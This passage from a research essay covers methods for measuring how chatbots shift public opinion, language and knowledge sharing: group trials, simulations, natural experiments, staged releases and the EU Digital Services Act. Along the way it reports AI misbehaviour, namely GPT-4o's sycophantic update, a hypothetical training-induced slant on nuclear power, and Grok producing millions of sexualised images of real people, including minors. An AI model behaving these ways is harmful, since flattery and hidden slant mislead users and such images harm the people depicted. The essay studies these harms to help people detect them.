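One remedy is to randomise towns instead of people. In the nuclear example, researchers would give the assistant to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, and would find the full three-point difference. They could also give it to half the people in a third set of towns. Comparing non-users there with people in the towns without the assistant would show a one-point spillover.

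Each group should contain most of the people who influence its members. Towns work for effects that spread through neighbours and local news, and schools work for effects that spread among pupils. Researchers can also randomise clusters of people in a social network who mostly talk to each other. A social media company can find these clusters in its data, but a chatbot company usually does not know who its users' friends are. None of these groups is fully separate, because people in different towns read the same newspapers and talk online.

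Group trials also need far more people, since residents of the same town tend to have similar views. Suppose researchers survey 500 people in each of 40 towns, and 2 per cent of the variation in opinion is between towns. Under the formula for correlated judgements, each town provides as much information as 500/(1 + 499 × 0.02), or about 46, independent people, so the 20,000 people surveyed count for about 1,800.

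With a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the difference between the two sets of towns would be about 2.3 points either way. Randomising the 20,000 people individually would have reduced it to about 0.7 points, but the researchers would have been measuring the wrong quantity. Surveying everyone in the 40 towns would only reduce the margin to about 2.2 points.

This trial could barely detect an effect of three points. It could not detect a slant that moves average opinion by 0.1 points, the more cautious of the earlier estimates. For a margin of error that small, researchers would need about 19,000 towns, or about 1,900 even if they had surveyed opinion beforehand and the results explained 90% of the variation between towns. Group trials are therefore best suited to effects that are large or spread easily.

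The trials of general-purpose chatbots described here all assigned individuals rather than whole groups. A developer would be well placed to test whole towns, because it can give different towns different versions of its product. Although it would be unethical to slant political answers on purpose for an experiment, the developer could randomly vary something on which it has no preference, such as whether an answer about nuclear power begins with the case for or the case against, provided that outsiders approved the plan and the public knew about it. If the order affected people's opinions, the developer would know that it had to alternate the order.

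### Simulated populations

Researchers cannot run a group trial before anyone has the product, so some use simulated users instead. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists simulation as one of three ways to study long-term use, alongside trials and field studies. It notes that participants drop out of long trials and that people may behave differently when researchers are observing them, problems that simulated users avoid.

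To build a simulated population, researchers write a profile for each member and tell a language model to respond as that person would. In Google's study of personalisation, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned survey answers into descriptions, which the chatbot used to tailor its advice. A score of 4 out of 5, for example, might become "often stays on task". A language model could use the same descriptions to imitate people. The simulated people can then talk to the new chatbot, talk to each other and answer an opinion survey. Researchers can run the same simulation with and without the chatbot, which is impossible with a real population.

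The value of the result depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones. Checking that they give the same survey answers as the public is a start, but they could hold realistic opinions and still change them far too easily. A better check would be to repeat a real trial. For example, simulated users could talk to Kirk and colleagues' chatbots for 20 sessions, to see whether they come to like the warm versions less but grow more attached to them, as the real participants did. The researchers would have to use a trial that was not in the model's training data, since otherwise the model might repeat the published result.

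Simulated users have already behaved oddly in simpler tests, such as the one who kept messaging GPT-5 from an ambulance. More basically, they have no life outside the conversation. A simulated person who gives up ChatGPT will ask his sister for a recipe only if someone has included a sister in the simulation and the model's output mentions her. Similarly, if the designers decide how easily neighbours persuade each other, the simulated total effect, including spillovers, will mostly reflect that decision.

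Simulated people who all run on one model are also likely to share its mistakes, so adding more of them would hardly help. If the new chatbot is built on the same model, the simulated people may find its answers, including their slant, more natural than real people would.

Before a release, a developer could still use a simulation to decide what to test on people. It might compare 1,000 political questions, then run a randomised trial on the 20 where simulated opinion shifted most. But a lack of change in the simulation would be a poor reason to skip the trial, because the simulated users may have missed the same slant as the grader.

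## Natural experiments and changes in public language and knowledge

When researchers can't randomise access to a chatbot, they can look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives one group access and denies it to another. The event might be a government ban, a service outage or a launch that reaches one country before its neighbour. Natural experiments involve the real product and can cover whole populations, so they can pick up spillovers that trials of individuals miss. But because researchers don't choose who has access, they have to show that the comparison is fair.

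### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a regulator suspends an AI assistant in one country while a neighbouring country keeps it, and pollsters measure average opposition to nuclear power in both.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that loses the assistant | 52 | 53 | +1 |
| Neighbour that keeps it | 47 | 50 | +3 |

Looking only at the first country, we might conclude that losing the assistant made people slightly more hostile to nuclear power. But opposition rose by three points in the neighbour, perhaps because both countries heard news of a leak at a reactor abroad. If the first country had followed its neighbour, opposition there would have reached 55. It reached only 53, so the estimated effect of the suspension is:

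(53 − 52) − (50 − 47) = −2 points

This method is called difference-in-differences. The two countries can start at different levels, as they do here, but the method only works if both would have changed by the same amount without the suspension. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two countries changed by similar amounts in earlier months. They also need to rule out other events that affected only one country. If the first country held an election in the same month as the suspension, the estimate would include the election's effect.

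### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled against ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI cut off access in Italy until late April. The suspension is a useful natural experiment because the reason for it was unrelated to what Italians were writing or thinking.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They found that Italian users' releases, meaning finished versions of a program, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Only about 2.4 per cent of the main group published a release on a given day, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

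A later version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced these results. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and separated programmers by experience. Less experienced Italians were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. Experienced programmers showed no systematic change overall, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners took longer to find and fix the mistakes.

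The same researchers studied the same event twice and got nearly opposite main results, so neither figure is a firm estimate of ChatGPT's effect on programmers. The later study also covers only four working days after the ban, because Easter followed. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or use GitHub Copilot, Claude or Bard instead. The study therefore measures the effect of making one product harder to use for a few days.

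*Beyond Code* (2025) uses a longer comparison, with developers in France and Portugal as the control group and separate periods before, during and after the ban. The third period is a valuable check because a change caused by the ban should fade once access returns, whereas an unrelated trend would probably continue.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared firms within Italy. During the ban, the share prices of firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse than those of less exposed firms. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and some may have feared a permanent ban or stricter rules, so the gap could be much larger than the damage done in one month.

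These studies measured work and share prices. The suspension would also have been a poor test of how the slanted answer on nuclear power affects opinion. Part of a conversation's effect can last for at least a month, so Italians would have kept some of ChatGPT's influence throughout the ban. Outages could show how much people depend on a chatbot at work, but they are even less suitable for studying opinion because they usually last hours, and few people would change their minds about nuclear power in that time.

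### A staggered launch

When a product launches in some countries first, researchers can compare countries over a longer period. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a petition site that gave people in some countries access to built-in AI. The researchers converted every petition into an embedding, as Clio does with conversations, and calculated the average similarity between all pairs of petitions from the same country and week.

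Before the launch, the average similarity was 0.240 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference-in-differences estimate was an increase of 0.056, or about 23 per cent, in the countries with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063). This is good evidence of homogenisation outside the laboratory, because people chose to publish these petitions.

Petitions can become more similar without becoming less effective, and the study found no change in outcomes. People's demands may not have become more alike, since campaigners can make different demands in the same style.

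### Counting excess words

Scientists in most countries gained access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so researchers have no obvious country to use as a comparison. They can instead compare what scientists wrote before and after they gained access.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that epidemiologists used to estimate excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists predicted how many people would have died in a normal year and subtracted that from the actual number of deaths. Kobak and colleagues did the same with word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

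Let F be the share of abstracts in a given year that contain a word at least once. The expected share in 2024, E, continues any rise between 2021 and 2022 for two more years:

E = F₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(F₂₀₂₂ − F₂₀₂₁, 0)

Suppose a word appeared in 10 per cent of abstracts in 2021 and 11 per cent in 2022. The formula predicts a share, E, of 13 per cent for 2024. If the observed share, O, is 18 per cent, the excess is O − E, or 5 percentage points. The formula skips 2023 because ChatGPT may already have affected that year's abstracts. If a word was becoming rarer, its predicted share for 2024 is the same as its 2022 share, which keeps the estimate of the excess low.

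The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. If the prediction is right, AI must have put the word into at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts. The true share of AI-assisted abstracts is probably higher, because some don't contain the word and others would have contained it without AI.

Kobak and colleagues then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a given group. A group of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The average, 13.5 per cent, is their lower bound and amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year. New subjects also bring new words, mostly nouns such as "coronavirus", but nearly all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

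Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed that the simple subtraction gives too low a figure. Let s be the share of papers written with AI help and M the share of those papers that contain the word. The observed frequency combines the two kinds of paper:

O = (1 − s) × E + s × M

Solving for s gives:

s = (O − E) / (M − E)

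Nobody knows M, but it can't be more than 1. Therefore:

s ≥ (O − E) / (1 − E)

In December 2025, for example, 50 per cent of abstracts in the sample contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. Subtraction gives a lower bound of 17 per cent, while the new formula gives 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent.

The bound gets closer to the true share if nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from the group. Holzwarth and colleagues chose groups for which this was probably true, and estimated that 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. A paper counts even if AI edited only one paragraph. For passages of about 255 words, they estimated 68 per cent in discussion sections and 32 per cent in methods sections.

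The estimate for the whole of 2025 was 85 per cent in South Korea and 28 per cent in Britain. Researchers who write in a second language have more to gain from a chatbot's help, but native speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting words typical of chatbots. Those words had been much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, but by 2025 the gap had almost closed. This is also homogenisation, though many of those researchers presumably welcomed it.

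The method is weakest in its prediction, because Holzwarth and colleagues extended a trend from 2018 to 2022 to the end of 2025, and human habits may have changed in the meantime. The estimate is too high if scientists picked up the words from reading AI-assisted papers, and too low if they began to avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues expect these effects to be smaller and slower than those of direct editing, and their figures roughly agree with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70 per cent of respondents used AI for writing assistance. The general conclusion seems safe, but the standard error of 3 points on the 89 per cent does not account for changes in human habits.

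### From writing into speech

A chatbot can add words to a paper that the scientist wouldn't normally use, so speech is a better test of whether scientists' own vocabulary has changed. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in abstracts. But speakers often prepare their talks in writing, perhaps with a chatbot.

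Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, dealt with this problem by studying unscripted podcasts. Their enlarged dataset covers 824,634 episodes, some from as late as April 2026. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech with about 90 per cent accuracy, and measured the share of episodes containing words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits a text.

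They compared how often different words were used because they could not compare people with and without access to ChatGPT. For "delve", they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose combined frequency had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release. They chose words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. If the frequency of "delve" diverged from that of the mixture after the release, ChatGPT was a likely cause.

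In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sport. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of them.

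Later, "delve" fell below its expected level. People had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Three minutes is a short delay, but the experiment makes it more believable that chatbots contributed to the change in podcasts.

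### What new words reveal about opinions

Changes in vocabulary are good evidence that a chatbot's habits can spread through a population without anyone intending it, but weak evidence that opinions have changed. People have little reason to resist saying "mug" instead of "cup", whereas many have reasons for their views on nuclear power and friends who will argue with them. Using a word like "delve" also doesn't show what someone thinks about nuclear power, because both supporters and opponents can use it.

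The research on speech suggests that people can absorb something from a chatbot without noticing, and Yakura and colleagues ask whether more important habits of thought might spread in the same way. Researchers would have to measure those habits directly. For example, they could track which argument podcast guests mention first when discussing nuclear power, and whether guests increasingly start with the one the chatbot puts first.

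The decline in the use of "delve" is less reassuring than it looks, because people could avoid the word once journalists and other users had pointed it out, and a slight bias in chatbots' answers is much harder to point out.

### Stack Overflow

People who ask a chatbot for help may stop asking in public. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is the best-studied case. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* suggests that chatbots could either help volunteers answer more questions or replace communities like Stack Overflow altogether.

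On Stack Overflow, replacement seems to have been the stronger effect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) report in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Activity had been falling since 2016, but at the earlier rate a drop of that size would have taken nearly three years.

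The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to allow for other causes of the decline. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Relative to these sites, Stack Overflow's activity was down by about 25 per cent after six months and by 15 per cent on average over the period. The researchers consider 25 per cent a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway.

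Stack Overflow's decline could have other causes. The site banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT's release, which may have reduced the number of answers, although the ban was a response to ChatGPT. Reddit did not see a comparable fall, which is evidence against a general loss of interest in online communities. The decline also tended to be larger for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had the most training data. That pattern is hard to explain unless people were using chatbots instead of the site.

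The studies differ on which posts disappeared. In the first six months, beginners and experts both posted less, and readers' votes did not indicate that the quality of posts had changed. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of questions about the Python language over a longer period. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent.

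These findings are compatible, because experts can ask easy questions and easy questions can be useful. The figures from Han and colleagues are also shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that people asked more hard questions than before. Easy questions declined mostly in subjects that already had many public answers, which may limit the loss.

People who never use a chatbot still lose out, because a chatbot's answer stays with one user and the company, while anyone can find and correct an answer on Stack Overflow. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, AI developers also lose public data for training future models, and the company with the most users gains data that its competitors can't see.

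*Coding Alone?* found a related change on GitHub, where the link between a programmer's output and their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions had weakened. Exchanges with new contacts and across projects declined less sharply. The programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels, so this does not prove that they cooperated less.

### Wikipedia and news sites

Han and colleagues cite earlier research that found participation also fell on Wikipedia. Visits to Wikipedia and news sites are harder to interpret than posts on Stack Overflow, because a fall in visits doesn't necessarily mean that people are reading less of the material. Search engines displayed facts from Wikipedia before ChatGPT existed, which saved people a visit, and they now add their own AI summaries. A chatbot can also repeat a newspaper's reporting without sending the reader to the newspaper's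 site.

A fall in visits might therefore come from chatbots, search engines or something else, such as a quiet year for news. Researchers could separate these causes by finding a search engine that introduced AI summaries in one language before another, and comparing visits to Wikipedia in those languages. Even a clear result would not show whether readers were worse informed. In the British trial on political knowledge, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the web.

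Readers who visit sources less often could also miss disagreements between them. If two newspapers describe the cost of a reactor differently, a chatbot could combine their articles into a single account, and the reader would not know they had disagreed.

### Audits of variety across models

Using several chatbots would restore some variety if their answers differed. To find out whether they do, researchers can ask many models the same open question many times each, because one model's answers can vary. They can then compare how similar the answers are within each model and between models.

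The best-known audit, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its main example, the models' metaphors about time supposedly fell into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the evidence and disagreed. They labelled what each metaphor compared time to, and neither these labels nor several statistical methods supported the claim that the metaphors fell into two groups. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe.

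An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose models' answers to one question have an average similarity of 0.8, answers to unrelated questions have 0.2, and different people's answers to the same question have 0.7. The models' similarity is 0.6 above the first baseline but only 0.1 above the second. Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the reported similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some effect remained, and they left open whether the "hivemind" is real.

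They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, contrary to the original paper's conclusion that developers would have to change how they train models. But most people who ask about nuclear power won't think to request variety, so a developer would have to build it into the product.

There are reasons to expect some similarity. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful and safe narrows the range of what they write. They accept that companies want varied ideas from models used for scientific research, but they expect less pressure for variety in everyday conversations, where they think users often prefer consistent answers.

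An audit of chatbot answers about nuclear power should measure which side they favour as well as how similar they are. Researchers could ask each major chatbot the same question 100 times and record which side its answers favoured. Similar wording would matter little if the answers were balanced, but if the chatbots all leaned the same way, switching between them would not correct for it. Such an audit measures only what chatbots say, so the petition study, which measured what people published, is more informative about society.

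### Attributing a change to one product

For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, GPT-3.5 dominated the consumer market and had an unusually distinctive vocabulary, so researchers could connect a change in speech to one company's models with some confidence. Yakura and colleagues warn that this has become harder as people use a wider range of models and providers. The excess-word method cannot separate the influence of different models, and a company can change the words its model uses unusually often with an update.

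Even perfect records of who used which product would not show how much each company contributed. Suppose three assistants each have a third of a country's users, and all three raise their users' opposition to nuclear power by one point. If a regulator bans one and its users move to the other two, opinion doesn't change. A natural experiment based on the ban would find that the assistant had no effect, as it would for either of the others. Each company could truthfully claim that removing its own product would make no difference, even though opposition would fall by a point if all three disappeared.

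Comparison groups also become less useful as more people use chatbots. If the effect is proportional to use, difference-in-differences measures the effect of universal use multiplied by the gap in use between the two groups. Suppose universal use would raise opposition by three points, and 80 per cent of people in one country use the assistant. Compared with a country where nobody uses it, the estimate is 2.4 points. If 40 per cent use it in the other country, the estimate falls to 1.2. If 80 per cent use it in both, the estimate is zero, although the assistant has raised opposition by 2.4 points in each.

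The Stack Overflow study already had this problem to a mild degree, because some users of the comparison sites had ChatGPT. A similar study would be harder today because chatbots have become much better at mathematics. Comparing the present with a prediction from past trends avoids the need for an unexposed group, but the prediction becomes less reliable every year. A forecast of public opinion in 2026 based on trends before 2022 would have to account for elections, wars and energy prices as well as chatbots.

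Researchers can still study changes to a product that everybody uses if the company first releases the new version in some randomly chosen places. Comparing those places with the rest would show whether the new version moved opinion more than the old one, but not the effect of any slant that both versions shared.

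## Turning evidence about society into company decisions and legal duties

Suppose a developer runs a good trial and finds that its assistant has made users slightly more opposed to nuclear power. Its safety framework probably won't specify a response, because such frameworks cover dangerous capabilities and a slant isn't one. The developer could change the model's usual answer, change the product around the model, or hold back the next version until it has measured the effect. European law may soon require it to act.

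### Defaults as policy

A default is what a model does when nobody has asked for anything else. Choosing one is more like setting a national curriculum than teaching a lesson, because the model repeats it in almost every conversation on the subject. A teacher who always begins with the case against nuclear power influences a few hundred pupils, and the teacher next door may do the opposite. If a billion people ask a model about nuclear power and 1 per cent specify how they want the answer organised, the default determines how the other 990 million answers are organised.

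A developer can't avoid having a default, because an answer that covers both sides has to begin with one of them. If nobody at the company chooses which, training will determine it by accident. But the developer can choose a default that favours neither side, such as a random order. If putting a side first moves readers 0.2 points towards it, a fixed order would move average opinion by 0.2 points, while a random order would leave it unchanged.

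Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model can adapt its tone to the conversation without being asked, but it should stay truthful and objective unless the user explicitly asks for something else. A user who merely sounds hostile to nuclear power should therefore get the same balance of arguments as a supporter. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity".

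OpenAI went further in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), pledging not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. But these commitments mostly concern deliberate acts, and the slant on nuclear power was unintended.

OpenAI's account of its own mistakes is more useful here. The company acknowledges that training can teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug. An employee would therefore have grounds to ask engineers to fix the slant without having to argue that nuclear power is good or bad, but someone would first have to find the slant and the employee would have to demonstrate it.

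Anthropic's constitution has the same problem of scale. All of Claude's users interact with the same character, so a bias in that character would reach all of them, just as a badly written rule would.

### Product features and the people who study them

The Model Spec describes only the model, but the product also includes features such as memory and custom instructions. If a trial showed that memory was making political answers more one-sided, engineers could stop the model from using memory on political questions. Such changes can be much quicker than retraining. When OpenAI discovered that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, it changed the system prompt the same night.

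OpenAI and Anthropic both employ researchers who study social effects, as their work on emotional dependence and users' judgement shows, but it is less clear whether those researchers can delay a release. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold". It also counts outside research and monitoring after release as evidence. A study of public opinion could therefore, in principle, reopen a decision. But the study would most naturally fall under harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has set no tiers, so nobody could say in advance what result would be bad enough.

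After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. That gives its researchers a better chance to object to a launch over political slant, which is a problem of behaviour. The company's leaders would still decide how much weight to give it.

Other developers may not have enough staff to look for effects on society. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

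### A staged release with a stopping rule

A developer can learn a lot by releasing a new version to a small group first. To act on what it learns, it should write down beforehand what it will measure, whom it will compare, and which result will stop the release. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy in April 2025.

Suppose the outcome is average opposition to nuclear power on a 100-point scale, four weeks after people receive the new version. The developer recruits volunteers from its users and randomly assigns half to the new version, while the others keep the old one. It sets a threshold of half a point in either direction. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a half-point shift would turn an evenly split referendum into a result of about 50.8 to 49.2.

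The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ²) / δ²

δ is the smallest effect the developer wants to detect, σ is the standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answers before and after the trial. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The last column of the table assumes that ρ is 0.8. If the developer surveys people only once, the formula does not include ρ.

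| Effect to detect (points) | Change in an even referendum (percentage points) | People per group, one survey | People per group, surveys before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 1,570 | 560 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 39,200 | 14,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 980,000 | 353,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. An academic team would struggle to recruit the 28,000 needed to detect a half-point effect, but a company with 800 million weekly users could do it by enrolling about one in 28,000 of them.

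The developer should not treat the absence of a detectable effect as permission to continue. A trial with 50 people would detect almost nothing, so that rule would reward companies for running small trials. It is better to make the developer show that any effect is small. With 20,000 people in each group and surveys before and after, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.3 points on either side of the estimate. The rule could then be:

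- If the whole interval lies within half a point of zero, extend the release.
- If the whole interval lies beyond half a point, withdraw the new version.
- Otherwise, keep the release at its current size and survey more people.

The release would go ahead with an estimate of 0.1 points, pause at 0.4 and end at 0.9. A version with no effect would pass on the first attempt about 83 per cent of the time.

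Testing more topics makes it harder for a harmless version to pass. With 20 topics and independent results, it would pass all of them at the first attempt only about 2 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 36,000 people per group, which a large company could still afford.

The developer could also survey fewer people by including only those who ask about nuclear power. If a fifth of users ask, a half-point shift in the overall average means a 2.5-point shift among those who asked, and surveying 800 of them per group would be as reliable as surveying 20,000 ordinary users. The comparison would stay fair as long as people asked before seeing an answer that might have influenced them. But the developer would have to search private conversations for mentions of nuclear power, and the trial would miss anyone who encountered the slant while asking about something else,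 such as an electricity bill.

Four weeks is not a long delay, given that OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it is too short to show the effects of years of use. The developer should therefore keep some volunteers on the old version for longer. The trial would also miss any slant that both versions shared. To detect a shared slant, the developer could give a third group answers that present each side in random order and at equal length. None of these comparisons would measure the effect of users persuading their friends. A trial of whole towns could, but it would need hundreds of towns to detect a difference of half a point.

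### The Digital Services Act

No company framework described here requires such a trial. The closest legal model is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA bases these duties on audience size, whereas safety frameworks base theirs on the model's capabilities.

ChatGPT is now one of these services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had classified ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so in early December it did not yet have to meet them. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The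 EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold.

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as the spread of illegal content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also include risks to civic discourse and the variety of the media. None of these risks has to come from a single event. A lawful, accurate answer that tilted a national debate could therefore count as a risk to civic discourse, so the DSA is much better suited to dealing with slanted answers than any of the companies' safety frameworks.

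It is less certain that the law covers every conversation. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it only sometimes searches the web. If ChatGPT searches the web before answering a question about nuclear power, the duties clearly apply. If it answers from its training alone, they may apply only if the chat function is a "related system" of the search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating it as one, but this is unsettled. If it isn't one, OpenAI would have to examine a slant in ChatGPT's answers only when ChatGPT had searched the web, which would be odd.

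#### Audits

An outside auditor must examine each designated service every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its global revenue for breaking the rules. Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

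But many auditors declined to judge subjects that regulators were already investigating, because the regulators had information that the auditors lacked. KPMG left out TikTok's protection of minors for this reason, and Deloitte left out seven risks at Shein, an online retailer. The public therefore gets no independent assessment of some of the subjects that worry regulators most.

Scott and Jahangir also found that several companies had changed how they score risks, so readers can't easily compare one year with the next. This is a particular problem for gradual harms. An auditor can see from one year's report that a platform sells dangerous toys, but a slow change in public debate may be visible only across several years' reports.

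#### Access to data

The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data for studying these risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers have a right to publicly accessible data on a service. This data is helpful for studying a social network but much less so for a chatbot, because only the user and the company can see a conversation (Belli, 2026, *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*).

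Belli, who co-founded Twitter's algorithm ethics team, doubts that voluntary access will last. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and in 2023, Twitter withdrew free data access for academics. A legal right to access is harder to withdraw, though companies can still resist it. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh accuses X (formerly Twitter) of blocking AlgorithmWatch's research on such images.

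For the slanted answer, approved researchers would ideally ask OpenAI for a random sample of answers about nuclear power, with personal details removed. They could then measure the slant themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's grader.

#### Enforcement against gradual harms

The Commission has begun to apply the DSA to harms that build up over many sessions. *Soziale Medien*, a report in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen, describes a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram create too great a risk of addiction, partly through personalised recommendations and autoplaying videos. AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) reports a similar finding about TikTok's "rabbit hole" effect, in which recommendations keep showing people the same kind of material.

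These cases are encouraging because a pattern of videos can matter even if no single video is illegal. But the findings are provisional, and the Commission has been slow to punish companies. By December it had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, AliExpress, Temu and X, a total of €870 million.

### Grok and the importance of volume

A scandal on X shows how the law works when a chatbot causes large-scale harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexualised positions.

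Outside researchers soon tried to count the images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified 12,995 images in a sample of 20,000 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok had made about 4.6 million images, so the CCDH estimated that just over three million were sexualised. The New York Times (2026) used a more cautious method and estimated that Grok had made 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

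The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the total, but the estimate for children is less precise. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* puts that estimate at 23,338 images. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the estimate is based on only about 101 images, and chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or establish whether people had consented, so its total is not a count of victims.

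Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations before these estimates appeared, so the timing does not suggest that the totals prompted them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an EU case on 26 January without mentioning a number of images. The number of images probably made the scandal impossible to ignore, but the EU case is about whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it submitted a risk report before doing so.

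X appears to have prepared badly. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Any system that relies on companies to assess themselves has this weakness, because a company can fail to examine the product that causes the trouble.

X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users in the second week of January and added technical blocks a few days later. The legal process took much longer. Ofcom, the British media regulator, did not reach the decision stage of its investigation until October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. The Commission's case was still unresolved on 3 December.

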